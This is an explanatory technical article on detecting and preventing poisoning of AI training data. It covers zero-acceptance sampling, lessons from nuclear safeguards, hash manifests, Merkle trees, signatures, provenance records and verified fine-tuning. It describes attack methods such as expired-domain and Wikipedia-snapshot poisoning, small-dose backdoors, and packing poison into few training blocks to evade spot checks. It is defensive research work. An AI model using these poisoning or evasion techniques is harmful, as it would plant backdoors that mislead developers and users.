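An operating characteristic curve shows how well a plan works. It plots the chance that the buyer accepts a lot against the percentage of the lot that is defective. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives the exact formula. For a lot with d defective items,

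chance of acceptance = sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(d, i) × C(N − d, n − i) / C(N, n)

Each term is the chance of finding exactly i defective items. If c is 0, only the first term remains, which is the chance of missing every defective item.

Buyer and seller usually settle on a plan by agreeing on two points on the curve. The first is the acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest percentage of defective items that the buyer considers satisfactory. The chance that the buyer rejects a lot of exactly that quality is the producer's risk. The second is the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), a percentage so high that the buyer wants to accept such a lot only rarely. The chance of accepting one is the consumer's risk. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, the producer's risk is often 5% and the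 consumer's risk is typically 10%.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* includes a plan for a lot of 1,000 items. The buyer inspects 134 and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. A lot with 1% defective items passes 96.6% of the time, and a lot with 5% passes 7.8% of the time. The plan suits both sides when the items are bolts, because the buyer can tolerate a few bad ones and the seller doesn't want a whole shipment sent back over them.

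### Why one poisoned item should fail the dataset

The same plan would be a poor defence against tampering. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a sample of 134 has a 76% chance of including at least one, but the plan would still accept the dataset 96.6% of the time. The inspector would usually see at least one poisoned example and still accept the dataset.

An inspector looking for tampering should use a zero-acceptance plan, in which c is 0 and a single poisoned item in the sample means the dataset is not accepted. Defective bolts mostly come from ordinary variation in a factory, so finding one is weak evidence about whether the rest are good enough. Someone who poisons a dataset, however, probably adds as many examples as the attack needs, so throwing out the one in the sample would leave the others in place. A zero-acceptance plan also gives the highest chance of stopping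 an attack for any given sample size.

Zero-acceptance plans already exist in industry. In 1996, the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-1916, a standard in which the acceptance number is always zero. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the reasoning was that companies committed to continuous improvement would not want a plan that allows for defects.

The usual objection to such plans is that they reject too many good lots. In another of the textbook's examples, 2% of items are defective and the buyer inspects 20 items from each lot. With an acceptance number of 1, about 94% of lots pass. With an acceptance number of 0, about a third fail, which most suppliers would find intolerable.

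This objection is weaker against an inspection for poison. A dataset that nobody has tampered with contains no poisoned items, so the plan can only reject it by mistake. Mistakes could still be common. If a check wrongly flags 1% of clean items, a sample of 1,190 will produce about 12 false alarms. The rule should therefore apply only to items that someone has confirmed as poisoned, and not to the spam, factual errors and clumsy writing that every large dataset contains.

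### Why the standard tables mislead

An inspector looking for a ready-made sample size will probably find ISO 2859-1 or its American counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. Both descend from tables that the US military developed during the Second World War to avoid inspecting every munition. AQLSchemes' *AQL Based Acceptance Sampling Schemes*, the guide to a statistics package, notes that the central entries in both are the same as in the last military version, MIL-STD-105E. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a summary of the latest edition, lists "data or records" among the things the international standard covers, so it might seem to suit training data.

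The inspector looks up the sample size in the tables by lot size and inspection level, normally level II. For every lot above 500,000 items, level II gives a sample of 1,250. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) reproduces the sample sizes from the previous edition. The list of main changes in the new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), doesn't mention the sample sizes.

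If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 1,250 has a 0.31% chance (about 1 in 320) of including any of them. Level III, the strictest, raises the sample to 2,000 and the chance to 0.5%. These figures already assume a zero-acceptance rule. The next table compares the level II samples with the samples an inspector would need.

| Items in the dataset | Level II sample | Chance of catching 250 poisoned items | Sample needed for 95% |
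|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 99.4% | 118 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 71% | 1,190 |
| 1 million | 1,250 | 27% | 11,910 |
| 100 million | 1,250 | 0.31% | 1.19 million |
| 3.87 billion | 1,250 | 0.008% | 46 million |

The standard sample is larger than necessary for the smallest dataset and nearly useless for the largest. The tables base sample sizes on a tolerable percentage of defective items, and a sample of a given size measures a percentage about equally well in large and small lots. If 1% of items are defective, 299 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one in any large lot. The tables don't account for an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents, which become harder to find as the dataset grows.

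The percentages are also too high. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) covers acceptable quality levels of 0.01% and above, and warns that its plans are unsuitable for defect rates in the parts-per-million range. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 0.01% is 10,000 documents. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250, which would be 2.5 parts per million.

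The sample size also depends on how the inspector divides the data into lots, even when the data and the attacker stay the same. A dataset of 100 million documents requires a sample of 1,250 if it is treated as one lot. If it is divided into 10,000 lots of 10,000, each lot requires a sample of 200, or 2 million documents in total. That larger sample would give a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents anywhere in the dataset.

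ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. If too many lots fail, the buyer switches to tighter inspection, and if quality stays high, the buyer may inspect less. ANSI says the purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep quality up. Under the 1989 version, ten accepted lots in a row could qualify a supplier for reduced inspection if a few other conditions held. The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping some lots. A dishonest data contractor could exploit these rules by delivering clean batches until the checks became lighter, and then delivering a poisoned one.

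A companion standard, ISO 2859-2 (ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, 2020), covers lots that arrive on their own. It drops the switching rules and starts from a "limiting quality", the level of defects that the buyer wants to be fairly sure of rejecting. This is closer to what a data inspector needs, but the level is still a rate of defects, so the inspector would do better to skip the tables and put d into the formula.

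### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

Nuclear inspectors face a more similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries have not secretly diverted nuclear material to weapons. At a power station, the operator might replace fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the uranium, with dummies. The inspectors need to know whether enough material is missing to make a bomb, rather than whether the percentage of dummies is tolerable.

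The method in *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training module from Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For low-enriched uranium, the kind in most reactor fuel, it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. The inspectors divide the significant quantity by the average amount in each item and round up. The result, D, is the smallest number of items the operator would have to falsify. It plays the same role as d does for poisoned data.

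The inspectors then draw a random sample large enough to have a chosen probability of including at least one of the D items. A single item that they can't verify fails the inspection, so this is a zero-acceptance plan. The IAEA calculates the sample size with the approximation above, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Geist's example is a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. Dividing 75 by 5.2 gives 14.4, so an operator would have to replace at least 15 assemblies. The IAEA wants a 50% chance of detection. The formula gives

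n = 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) = 4.5

which rounds up to 5. The inspectors pick five assemblies at random and measure whether they contain nuclear material. By the exact formula, checking four would give a 48.4% chance of detection and checking five gives 56.4%, so five really is the minimum.

They also count all 100 assemblies. Counting takes little effort and covers every assembly, but it doesn't distinguish dummies from real fuel. Hash checks on training data have the same strengths and weakness.

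The IAEA's formula is close enough to the exact one for practical use. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards, the exact formula gives the same sample size or one at most three smaller. For instance, a 90% chance of detection at Geist's power station requires 15 assemblies by the approximation and 14 by the exact formula. Saving one measurement can be worthwhile when each is expensive, but the difference is negligible for a sample of a million documents.

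The IAEA requires different detection probabilities for different materials and checks. Geist lists 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are closest to use in a weapon, 50% for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and 20% for checking the seals on that second group of materials. A developer could likewise set different levels for different risks. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% would require samples of about 917,000, 277,000 and 89,000 documents, respectively.

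A nuclear operator can also try to hide a diversion by taking a little material from many containers. In plants that handle loose material, such as fuel factories, the IAEA therefore combines quick measurements, which show whether any material is present, with more precise ones that can detect small shortfalls. In Geist's example, for a 50% chance of detecting a diversion from 200 items of about 5 kg each, inspectors make six quick measurements, three more precise ones and one laboratory analysis. Data inspectors can likewise combine quick reads with a few thorough analyses, since some poisoned items are much harder to recognise than others.

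The comparison is weakest on the choice of d. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but a better attack could reduce the amount of poisoned data needed at any time. An inspector should therefore record the value of d used to calculate each sample size, so that a developer can recalculate the detection probability when new results come out.

### What a clean sample proves

Sometimes the budget determines the sample size. Suppose a developer can afford to have people read 3,000 documents, which would take about 225 hours and cost $6,750. The reviewers draw the documents at random from a set of 100 million and find nothing wrong. The developer will want to know how many poisoned documents could still be in the set.

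The formula can answer this in reverse. In the exact expression, swapping n and d makes no difference to the result, because it doesn't matter whether we think of the sample missing the poison or the poison missing the sample. The approximation therefore works with the two swapped, and it is very accurate when the sample is a tiny part of the dataset:

d = N(1 − β^(1/n))

With N at 100 million, n at 3,000 and β at 5%, this comes to about 99,800. If the dataset contained at least that many poisoned documents, a sample of 3,000 would have at most a 5% chance of including none. The 3,000 clean reads therefore give 95% confidence that the dataset contains fewer than about 100,000 poisoned documents. That limit is only 0.1% of the dataset, but it is 400 times the number that the gibberish backdoor needed.

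The strength of the result depends on the attack. The next table gives the chance that the 3,000 reads would have caught different amounts of poison.

| Poisoned documents among 100 million | Chance that 3,000 reads include at least one |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75% |
| 2,500 | 7.2% |
| 50,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 95% |
| 500,000 | More than 99.99% |

The clean sample almost completely rules out the most successful agent backdoor, but it provides almost no evidence against an attack with 250 documents. Even if that attack had taken place, there was a more than 99% chance that the reviewers would have found no poison. A developer who reports only that "reviewers read 3,000 random documents and found no poison" doesn't tell readers which of these attacks the inspection could have caught.

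A clean sample of 3,000 items puts a much lower limit on the number of poisoned items when the dataset is small. If the sample comes from 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the limit is at most 98 poisoned examples. That is still about 0.1% of the data, but the count is a thousand times lower. Several of the fine-tuning attacks need fewer than 98 poisoned examples.

### Whether sampling in stages saves work

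Factories often cut inspection costs by sampling in stages. In double sampling, the buyer inspects a small first sample and draws a second only if the result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a double version of the plan for 1,000 items. The buyer inspects 88 items, accepts the lot if at most 1 is defective and rejects it if at least 4 are. With 2 or 3 defective items, the buyer inspects another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most 4 defective items in total. This gives almost the same protection as the single sample of 134, but a perfect lot passes after 88 inspections, about a third fewer.

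Plans with more stages can save more inspections. For lots of 3,201 to 10,000 items with an acceptable quality level of 1.5%, AQLSchemes compares plans including a single plan that takes 200 items, a double plan that takes one or two samples of 125, and a multiple plan that takes up to seven samples of 50. A lot with no defects passes the multiple plan after 50 inspections.

An inspector looking for poison can't save work on clean data this way. The factory plans can accept a perfect lot early because they tolerate some defects, and a very good first sample suggests that the lot is comfortably within the limit. A zero-acceptance plan tolerates none, so the inspector can stop early only to reject the dataset after finding a poisoned item. Otherwise, the inspector has to read the full sample to reach the chosen detection probability.

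Sequential sampling, in which the inspector decides after every item whether to continue, has the same limit. The best-known version, Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s, compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. Here, the hypotheses would be that the data contains no poison and that it contains d poisoned items. A single poisoned item rules out the first hypothesis. Each clean item multiplies the relative support for the second by 1 − d/N, and the test accepts the data when that support falls to β, which takes almost exactly as many items as the fixed plan.

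Reading one item at a time saves work when the data is poisoned, because the inspector can stop at the first confirmed find. With 250 poisoned items among 100,000, the inspector would read about 380 items on average instead of 1,190. But most datasets are presumably clean, and those require reading all 1,190. An inspector who wants to know how far the tampering goes also has reason to continue after the first find.

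The more useful advantage is that the inspector doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance. The inspector can put the whole frozen dataset into a random order once and read from the top. If no poison has turned up by the time the money runs out, the clean-sample formula gives the upper limit on poisoned documents that the sample so far supports. For 100 million documents, about 600 clean reads limit the poison to 500,000 documents, 3,000 limit it to 100,000, 120,000 limit it to 2,500, and 1.19 million limit it to 250. If more money arrives later, the reviewers can continue from where they stopped, and the documents they have already read still count toward the sample.

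## Fix the data with hashes and verify that it has not changed

The developer can use random sampling to look for poison that was already in the dataset when they accepted it. To detect later changes, they can compare hashes of every item, which catches subtle changes as easily as crude ones.

### Hashes and manifests

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing one, so an attacker can't edit a training example without changing its hash.

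A manifest lists every item in a dataset and its hash. To check the dataset later, a program hashes each item again and compares the result with the manifest. PyTorch's *HashChecker*, a component for loading training data, does this as files load and raises an error if a hash doesn't match. The developer should also check that every item on the manifest is still in the dataset. Deleting examples of a model refusing harmful requests could also change the trained model's behaviour, and a program that only checks the files it receives would not detect the deletion.

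Hashing is fast enough to cover every document. Suppose a word takes six bytes and one processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, a modest speed for current hardware. The 100 million documents in the earlier cost estimate come to about 675 gigabytes, which one core can hash in 23 minutes. Olmo 3's main mix of 3.87 billion documents would take one core about 15 hours, or 100 cores about 9 minutes if the storage can keep up.

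Sampling is far worse at finding changed examples. If an employee replaces 10 of 100,000 accepted examples, the hash check finds all ten, but an inspector would have to reread about a quarter of the dataset to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

### Merkle trees

The hashes for 100 million documents take up 3.2 gigabytes, which is a lot to publish or send to an auditor. A developer can condense them into a single hash by hashing the manifest. A Merkle tree also produces a single hash, but it lets people check one item without the rest of the manifest.

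Take a dataset with four examples, A, B, C and D. To keep the arithmetic short, the hashes below are two-digit numbers. The rule for combining two hashes multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. A real tree would use SHA-256 at every step because this toy rule is trivial to cheat.

| Level | Original data | After someone changes C |
|---|---|---|
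| Single examples | A 12, B 47, C 83, D 30 | A 12, B 47, C 21, D 30 |
| Pairs | AB 65, CD 59 | AB 65, CD 73 |
| Root | 08 | 06 |

The single hash at the top is called the root. Changing C changes the hash of the pair CD, which changes the root from 08 to 06. Anyone who kept the original root can see that the data has changed. They can then find the altered example by comparing the two trees from the top down. The hash of AB is still 65, so the change must be in C or D.

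An auditor can also use the root to check one example alone. Suppose an auditor who has only the root, 08, asks a data supplier for C. The supplier sends C together with D's hash, 30, and the hash of the pair AB, 65. The auditor hashes C to get 83, combines 83 with 30 to get 59, and combines 65 with 59 to get 08. If the supplier had sent a cleaned-up version of C, the result would not have matched the root.

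Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to this proof. The proof for one item needs 17 hashes in a dataset of 100,000 items and 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, in a dataset of 100 million.

An auditor can therefore inspect a random sample of a dataset that someone else holds. The supplier hands over the root before the auditor chooses which items to read. The supplier then can't swap poisoned items in the sample for clean ones, because the clean ones wouldn't match the root.

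### Signatures and commitments

These checks work only if the verifier has the right root. An employee who can edit both the dataset and the manifest can replace 300 examples and recompute the hashes, and the altered data will match the manifest. Publishers sometimes make this easier by keeping the dataset and manifest together. For example, NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2* accompanies an archive of CT scans. A file like this shows whether a download was damaged, but if it is on the same server as the archive, an intruder could replace both.

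The solution is to commit to the root by putting it where the tamperer can't change it. The developer can deposit it with an auditor or publish it in a log that allows new entries but no edits. The root of a large dataset reveals practically nothing about the contents, so the developer can publish it and still keep the data secret.

A digital signature shows who approved the root. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the root, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that root and that signer. If a data contractor signs each delivery, any change made on the way will make the signature check fail.

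Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a tool for signing AI models. The tool hashes every file in a folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It also works on folders of training data. Signers can identify themselves through an existing online account instead of keeping a private key secure for years. Sigstore then certifies a temporary key and records the signature in a public log.

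Tools made specifically for datasets are newer. *Datasig* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tool that fingerprints training datasets for AI bills of materials, which are inventories of what went into an AI system. According to Trail of Bits, most organisations that suffer a poisoning attack can't say what data they trained on. A fingerprint can help them identify that data, but they need a signature to show who approved it.

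### What hash checks miss

A matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since the hash was computed, so data poisoned before then will still pass. For example, developers usually train on Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker could predict roughly when the snapshot process would reach each article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if volunteers soon reverted it on the live site, and the snapshot's hash would still be valid. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia mentioned earlier comes from this analysis.

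The researchers recommended that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

If a contractor hashes and signs each batch on finishing it, the developer can detect any later change. If the developer computes the first hash a month later, that hash can't be used to detect changes made during the month.

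Someone who steals the contractor's private key can sign poisoned data, and the signature will still be valid. Storing the key in a hardware device makes it harder to steal. If signatures are recorded in a public log, the contractor can search it for any it never made. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for dataset publishers, modelled on those that track website certificates. These would make it harder for an intruder who took over a publisher to send different versions of a dataset to different users.

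Each preprocessing step, such as stripping the formatting from web pages, removing duplicates or converting text to tokens, changes the data, so the old hashes no longer match. The developer should therefore hash the data before and after every step and keep the code and settings. If a step always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can rerun it and compare hashes. If the step uses a language model to rewrite millions of documents, rerunning all of it may cost too much. The auditor can then rerun a random sample, provided the developer set the model up to give repeatable output, but a sample can miss a small change.

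The final check should happen as the data enters training, because files can change after they pass an earlier check. The training program has to read every item then anyway, so hashing each one adds little work.

### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because of cost, privacy and copyright. Users download the pictures later, sometimes after years, and an attacker can buy domains that have expired in the meantime.

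Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, this way for $60 a year. That is around 41,000 images, and an attack can succeed with far fewer. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, they could make it misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. With another 1,000 replacements, they made a safety filter label a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

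New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting the 747 million addresses in COYO-700M took almost a year. On the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way, and found none. One domain in the CC3M dataset was serving different images under a new owner, but that owner was a domain speculator showing advertisements.

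Discarding every image that doesn't match the publisher's hash stops the attack completely but also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million images from a 2018 download of CC3M. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, and if nearly all of the other 1.8 million had changed in harmless ways like these, the check has a false positive rate of about 62%.

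Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, would save many of these images because they are designed to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash, so these hashes offer little protection against deliberate tampering. A developer with the storage and the legal right to keep the original files can do so and avoid choosing between losing images and weakening protection.

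Practice has improved since 2023, though unevenly. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Address lists remain in use. LAION's *Open by default*, a catalogue of the non-profit's projects, includes a collection of 1.3 billion video addresses.

LAION (2024) announces Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned-up list of 5.5 billion images, and credits the 2023 research for the list's hashes. It says the hashes let users accept only images that match the ones LAION originally checked. LAION also removed 2,236 links to suspected illegal images by comparing hashes with lists from child protection organisations, so nobody had to open the links. A developer who finds poison could circulate its hashes in the same way.

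The announcement mentions the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, whereas Carlini and colleagues describe SHA-256. Cryptographers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, but they have no practical way to match the hash of a file that someone else made. MD5 would therefore stop a person who buys an expired domain from swapping the picture undetected. It might not stop the person who posted the original picture, who could have prepared harmless and poisoned versions with the same hash.

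Users also have to turn the check on. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from a program called img2dataset. According to its documentation (PyPI's *img2dataset*), the program computes a SHA-256 hash for every image by default but compares it with the publisher's hash only if the user asks. A user who keeps the default settings therefore gets a record of what they downloaded but no warning if an image has changed.

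### Checking data on someone else's servers

When a developer stores data with a cloud company, rehashing all of it may mean downloading it first. Spot checks are useful here too. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to check a remote file without retrieving it.

Before uploading the file, the client divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each one. The server stores the tags along with the file, and the client keeps only the key. To run a check, the client names some random blocks. The server combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the client verifies with the key. The server can't produce a valid proof if it has lost or altered any of those blocks or tags.

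The longer journal version, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example with 10,000 blocks. If the server has altered 1% of them, checking 460 random blocks gives a better than 99% chance of detection. This follows from the approximate formula for sampling items, with 4.6% of the blocks in the sample and 100 of them altered:

1 − (1 − 0.046)^100 = 99.1%

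With ten altered blocks, the chance of detection falls to 38%, and with one it is only 4.6%. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks are unsatisfactory for such small changes. They suggest storing extra data that lets the client rebuild a few damaged blocks. An attacker would then have to damage many blocks to destroy any data permanently, and spot checks would probably catch that.

Rebuilding protects an archive, but a developer about to train on the data can more simply hash every item as it loads. Spot checks make more sense as an early warning during the months when an accepted dataset sits in storage.

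### Checking that a provider trained on the agreed data

Many companies pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on their data, and never see the model's weights. A company can prove what data it sent, but not what data the provider used. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how one of the provider's employees could add a backdoor to the training set and then delete the evidence.

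The AFTUNE system divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few consecutive training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with, then repeats the calculations for those blocks and checks that the results match the saved numbers, allowing for rounding.

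The provider has to send all the hashes before it learns which blocks the client will check, so it is then too late to change the records. The client also hashes its own data in advance, so the blocks that take in training examples have to start from data that matches those hashes. If a provider submitted the correct data hashes but trained on something else, repeating the calculation would give a different result from the one the provider saved.

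If the provider tampered with k blocks and the client checks a random fraction π of them, then

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

This is the same approximation as before, with π in place of the sampling fraction f and k in place of the dose d, but k can be far smaller than the number of poisoned examples. Jin and colleagues consider an earlier attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. At 16 examples per step, an attacker can pack them into 88 steps. With four steps per block, they affect as few as 22 of the blocks that take in data. Checking 10% of all such blocks gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%.

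Smaller attacks are much harder to catch this way. An attacker could fit 250 poisoned examples into four blocks, which lowers the chance of detection to 34%. Ten examples, the number suggested earlier for fine-tuning, fit into one block, which lowers it to 10%. Packing might make the poison less effective, since Souly and colleagues found that poisoned samples had less effect when many shared a batch, but a client can't rely on that.

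A table in the paper also lists a 97.8% detection probability for "input-only" checks at a rate of 10%, which seems to conflict with these figures. That row covers a run with 2,048 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The run has 128 blocks, of which 16 are input blocks that take in data, and the poison affects at least two of those. Checking 10% of the 16 input blocks would give only about a 19% chance of detection. The 97.8% makes sense if the client checks 10% of all 128 blocks, or about 13, and chooses only input blocks. The client would then check about four fifths of the input blocks, for which the exact formula gives 97.5%.

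AFTUNE added 11% to 36% to the training time of the two language models in the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Larger blocks added less time. Those tests used a simple training algorithm called SGD. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33%. The provider also had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, 100,000 examples would require roughly 6 to 15 terabytes.

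A client worried about small doses could check every input block. For Llama with four-step blocks, each check takes 21 seconds plus up to 7 seconds of preparation. A run on 100,000 examples has about 1,560 input blocks, so checking them all would take around 12 hours on one machine, and several machines could share the work. Checking every block would catch a swap of even one example if its effect on the block exceeds the rounding allowance.

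This check would not catch a provider who leaves the data alone and edits the model's weights directly. Such an edit can affect a single block anywhere in the run, so checking half of all the blocks gives only a 50% chance of finding it. If the client's own data already contained poison, AFTUNE would simply confirm that the provider had trained on it.

### Checking a developer's account of its training data

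An outside auditor who receives a finished model and a dataset may have only the developer's word that the model was trained on that dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to test this. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The first method ties the training run to the dataset. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the data:

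seed = H(H(x₁), H(x₂), …, H(x_N), r)

H is a hash function, x₁ to x_N are the items in the dataset, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one item produces an unrelated seed and therefore an unrelated order. This makes it extremely difficult to train on one dataset and then invent a more innocent one that fits the same checkpoints.

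The second method works because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an effect that fades as training continues. If the developer says that certain documents came between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the tenth should predict them better than the ninth did. The researchers confirmed this on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose faked checkpoints, and the new checks would add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training.

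Extra data that the developer keeps secret is harder to find, because the auditor can't test whether a model has memorized documents the auditor has never seen. The auditor has to repeat part of the training and see whether the weights come out the same. In one experiment, researchers secretly added 5% more data to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 run, and retraining that segment exposed it.

Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so the addition came to roughly 25 million. The 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor contained 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training, so the developer can't compute a seed from it in advance.

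## Record where the data came from and who handled it

Hash checks can't reveal poison that was there from the start. To judge that risk, the developer needs a provenance record of where each item came from, who handled it and how they changed it.

### What the record should hold

The record needs the full address of each web page, or the name of the person who wrote each contracted example. A broad label such as "web crawl" is little help if one website turns out to be malicious. The record also needs the time of collection, because sources often become untrustworthy at a particular moment. If a domain changed owners on 3 March, the developer can keep the pages collected in February and set aside those from April.

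The record should name the collector too, whether that was a crawler, a supplier or an employee, since whoever collected an item could have altered it. For each later change, it should give the version and settings of the code that made the change. If a language model wrote or rewrote the text, the developer should record the model, its version and the prompt. Examples for training AI agents often come from another model working through tasks with websites and software tools. An attacker who controls one of those websites can poison the examples without touching the model or the dataset, so the record should also list those websites.

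The last two parts are the name of whoever approved the item and the hashes from before and after each step. The output hash of one step must equal the input hash of the next, so an edit between steps causes a mismatch. An inserted document stands out because its hash matches no earlier step's output. To expose deletions, the record should also list every item that a filter removed.

These records take up little space. Code versions, settings and approvers are the same for millions of documents, so the developer can store them once per job. Each document then needs only four hashes and 100 bytes for its address and time, which comes to about 23 gigabytes for 100 million documents, or 3% of the size of the text.

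### One web page on its way into training

Take a page about bicycle repair on a hobbyist's website. The table follows it from the website to a training batch.

| Step | What the record should hold | Tampering that would leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or a visitor writes the text | Nothing, because collection has not started | None |
| A crawler downloads the page | Address, time, crawler version, hash of the raw page | A special version shown only to this crawler, if another archive has a copy from the same time |
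| A program extracts the text | Code version, hashes of the raw page and the text | An edit to the text, because rerunning the code gives a different result |
| Filters keep or remove it | Filter versions, settings, decision, hash | A document that skipped the filters, or one that vanished without a filter removing it |
| An employee approves the dataset | Name, time, signature on the root hash | Any change after approval |
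| The training program puts it in a batch | Random seed, batch number, hash | A document that someone swapped, repeated or moved |

The final row matters because, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, the order of the data alone can decide whether a backdoor survives.

The first row is the weak point. If a visitor posts a poisoned comment under the bicycle article, every later hash will match and every program will have worked correctly. The record can still help, because it shows which page the text came from and so whether strangers could write on it. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of crawled pages. If the same share held in a dataset of 100 million documents, an inspector looking for planted comments could sample from 3.4 million documents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the inspector would need to read about 40,000 documents instead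 of 1.19 million.

### How records reduce the amount of reading

Developers often reuse data from one model to the next. Suppose inspectors sampled from 80 million of the 100 million documents for an earlier model, and the hashes of those 80 million still match. Sampling only the 20 million new documents at the same 1.19% rate takes 238,000 reads, which saves about $2.1 million in reviewers' time at the earlier estimate of $2.25 per document.

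An attacker can't get around this by splitting 250 poisoned documents between the old and new data. The inspectors had the same chance of drawing each one, so the overall detection probability is still 95%. But if researchers have since discovered a kind of poison that the reviewers of the old sample would not have recognised, someone should check the old documents again.

Provenance records also let the inspector divide the data into strata, such as encyclopedia articles, web comments and examples from a new contractor, and read more from the riskier ones. But a supplier who can label web comments as encyclopedia articles can put poisoned examples in the stratum that inspectors read least, so the developer should confirm the source independently instead of copying the supplier's label.

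The third saving comes after a reviewer finds a poisoned example. If 50 contractors each wrote 2,000 of the dataset's 100,000 examples, reading the other 1,999 by the same contractor costs about $4,500. Without a record of who wrote what, the developer might have to pay $225,000 to read the whole dataset.

### What governments recommend

*AI Data Security* (May 2025) is the main official guidance on the subject. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

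The agencies recommend keeping provenance in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no edits, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. The original data should carry a signature, and whoever makes a later revision should sign it. Even a permanent change as small as cropping an image should create a new entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies say to abort training and audit the whole database for changes.

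They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from "known compromised data". A supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign such a statement. A more useful certificate would say how many items the supplier inspected and how they chose them.

Web crawls have no trusted publisher to supply the first hash, so the agencies suggest trusting material only when several sources agree. For example, a developer might keep an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This would be hard to apply to ordinary text, because many valuable passages in a large crawl each appear on only one page. The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled datasets not to use them until there are better ways to establish trust.

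The agencies' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small amount of poison now looks outdated, because the dose experiments described earlier suggest that this does little against backdoors and can even help them work.

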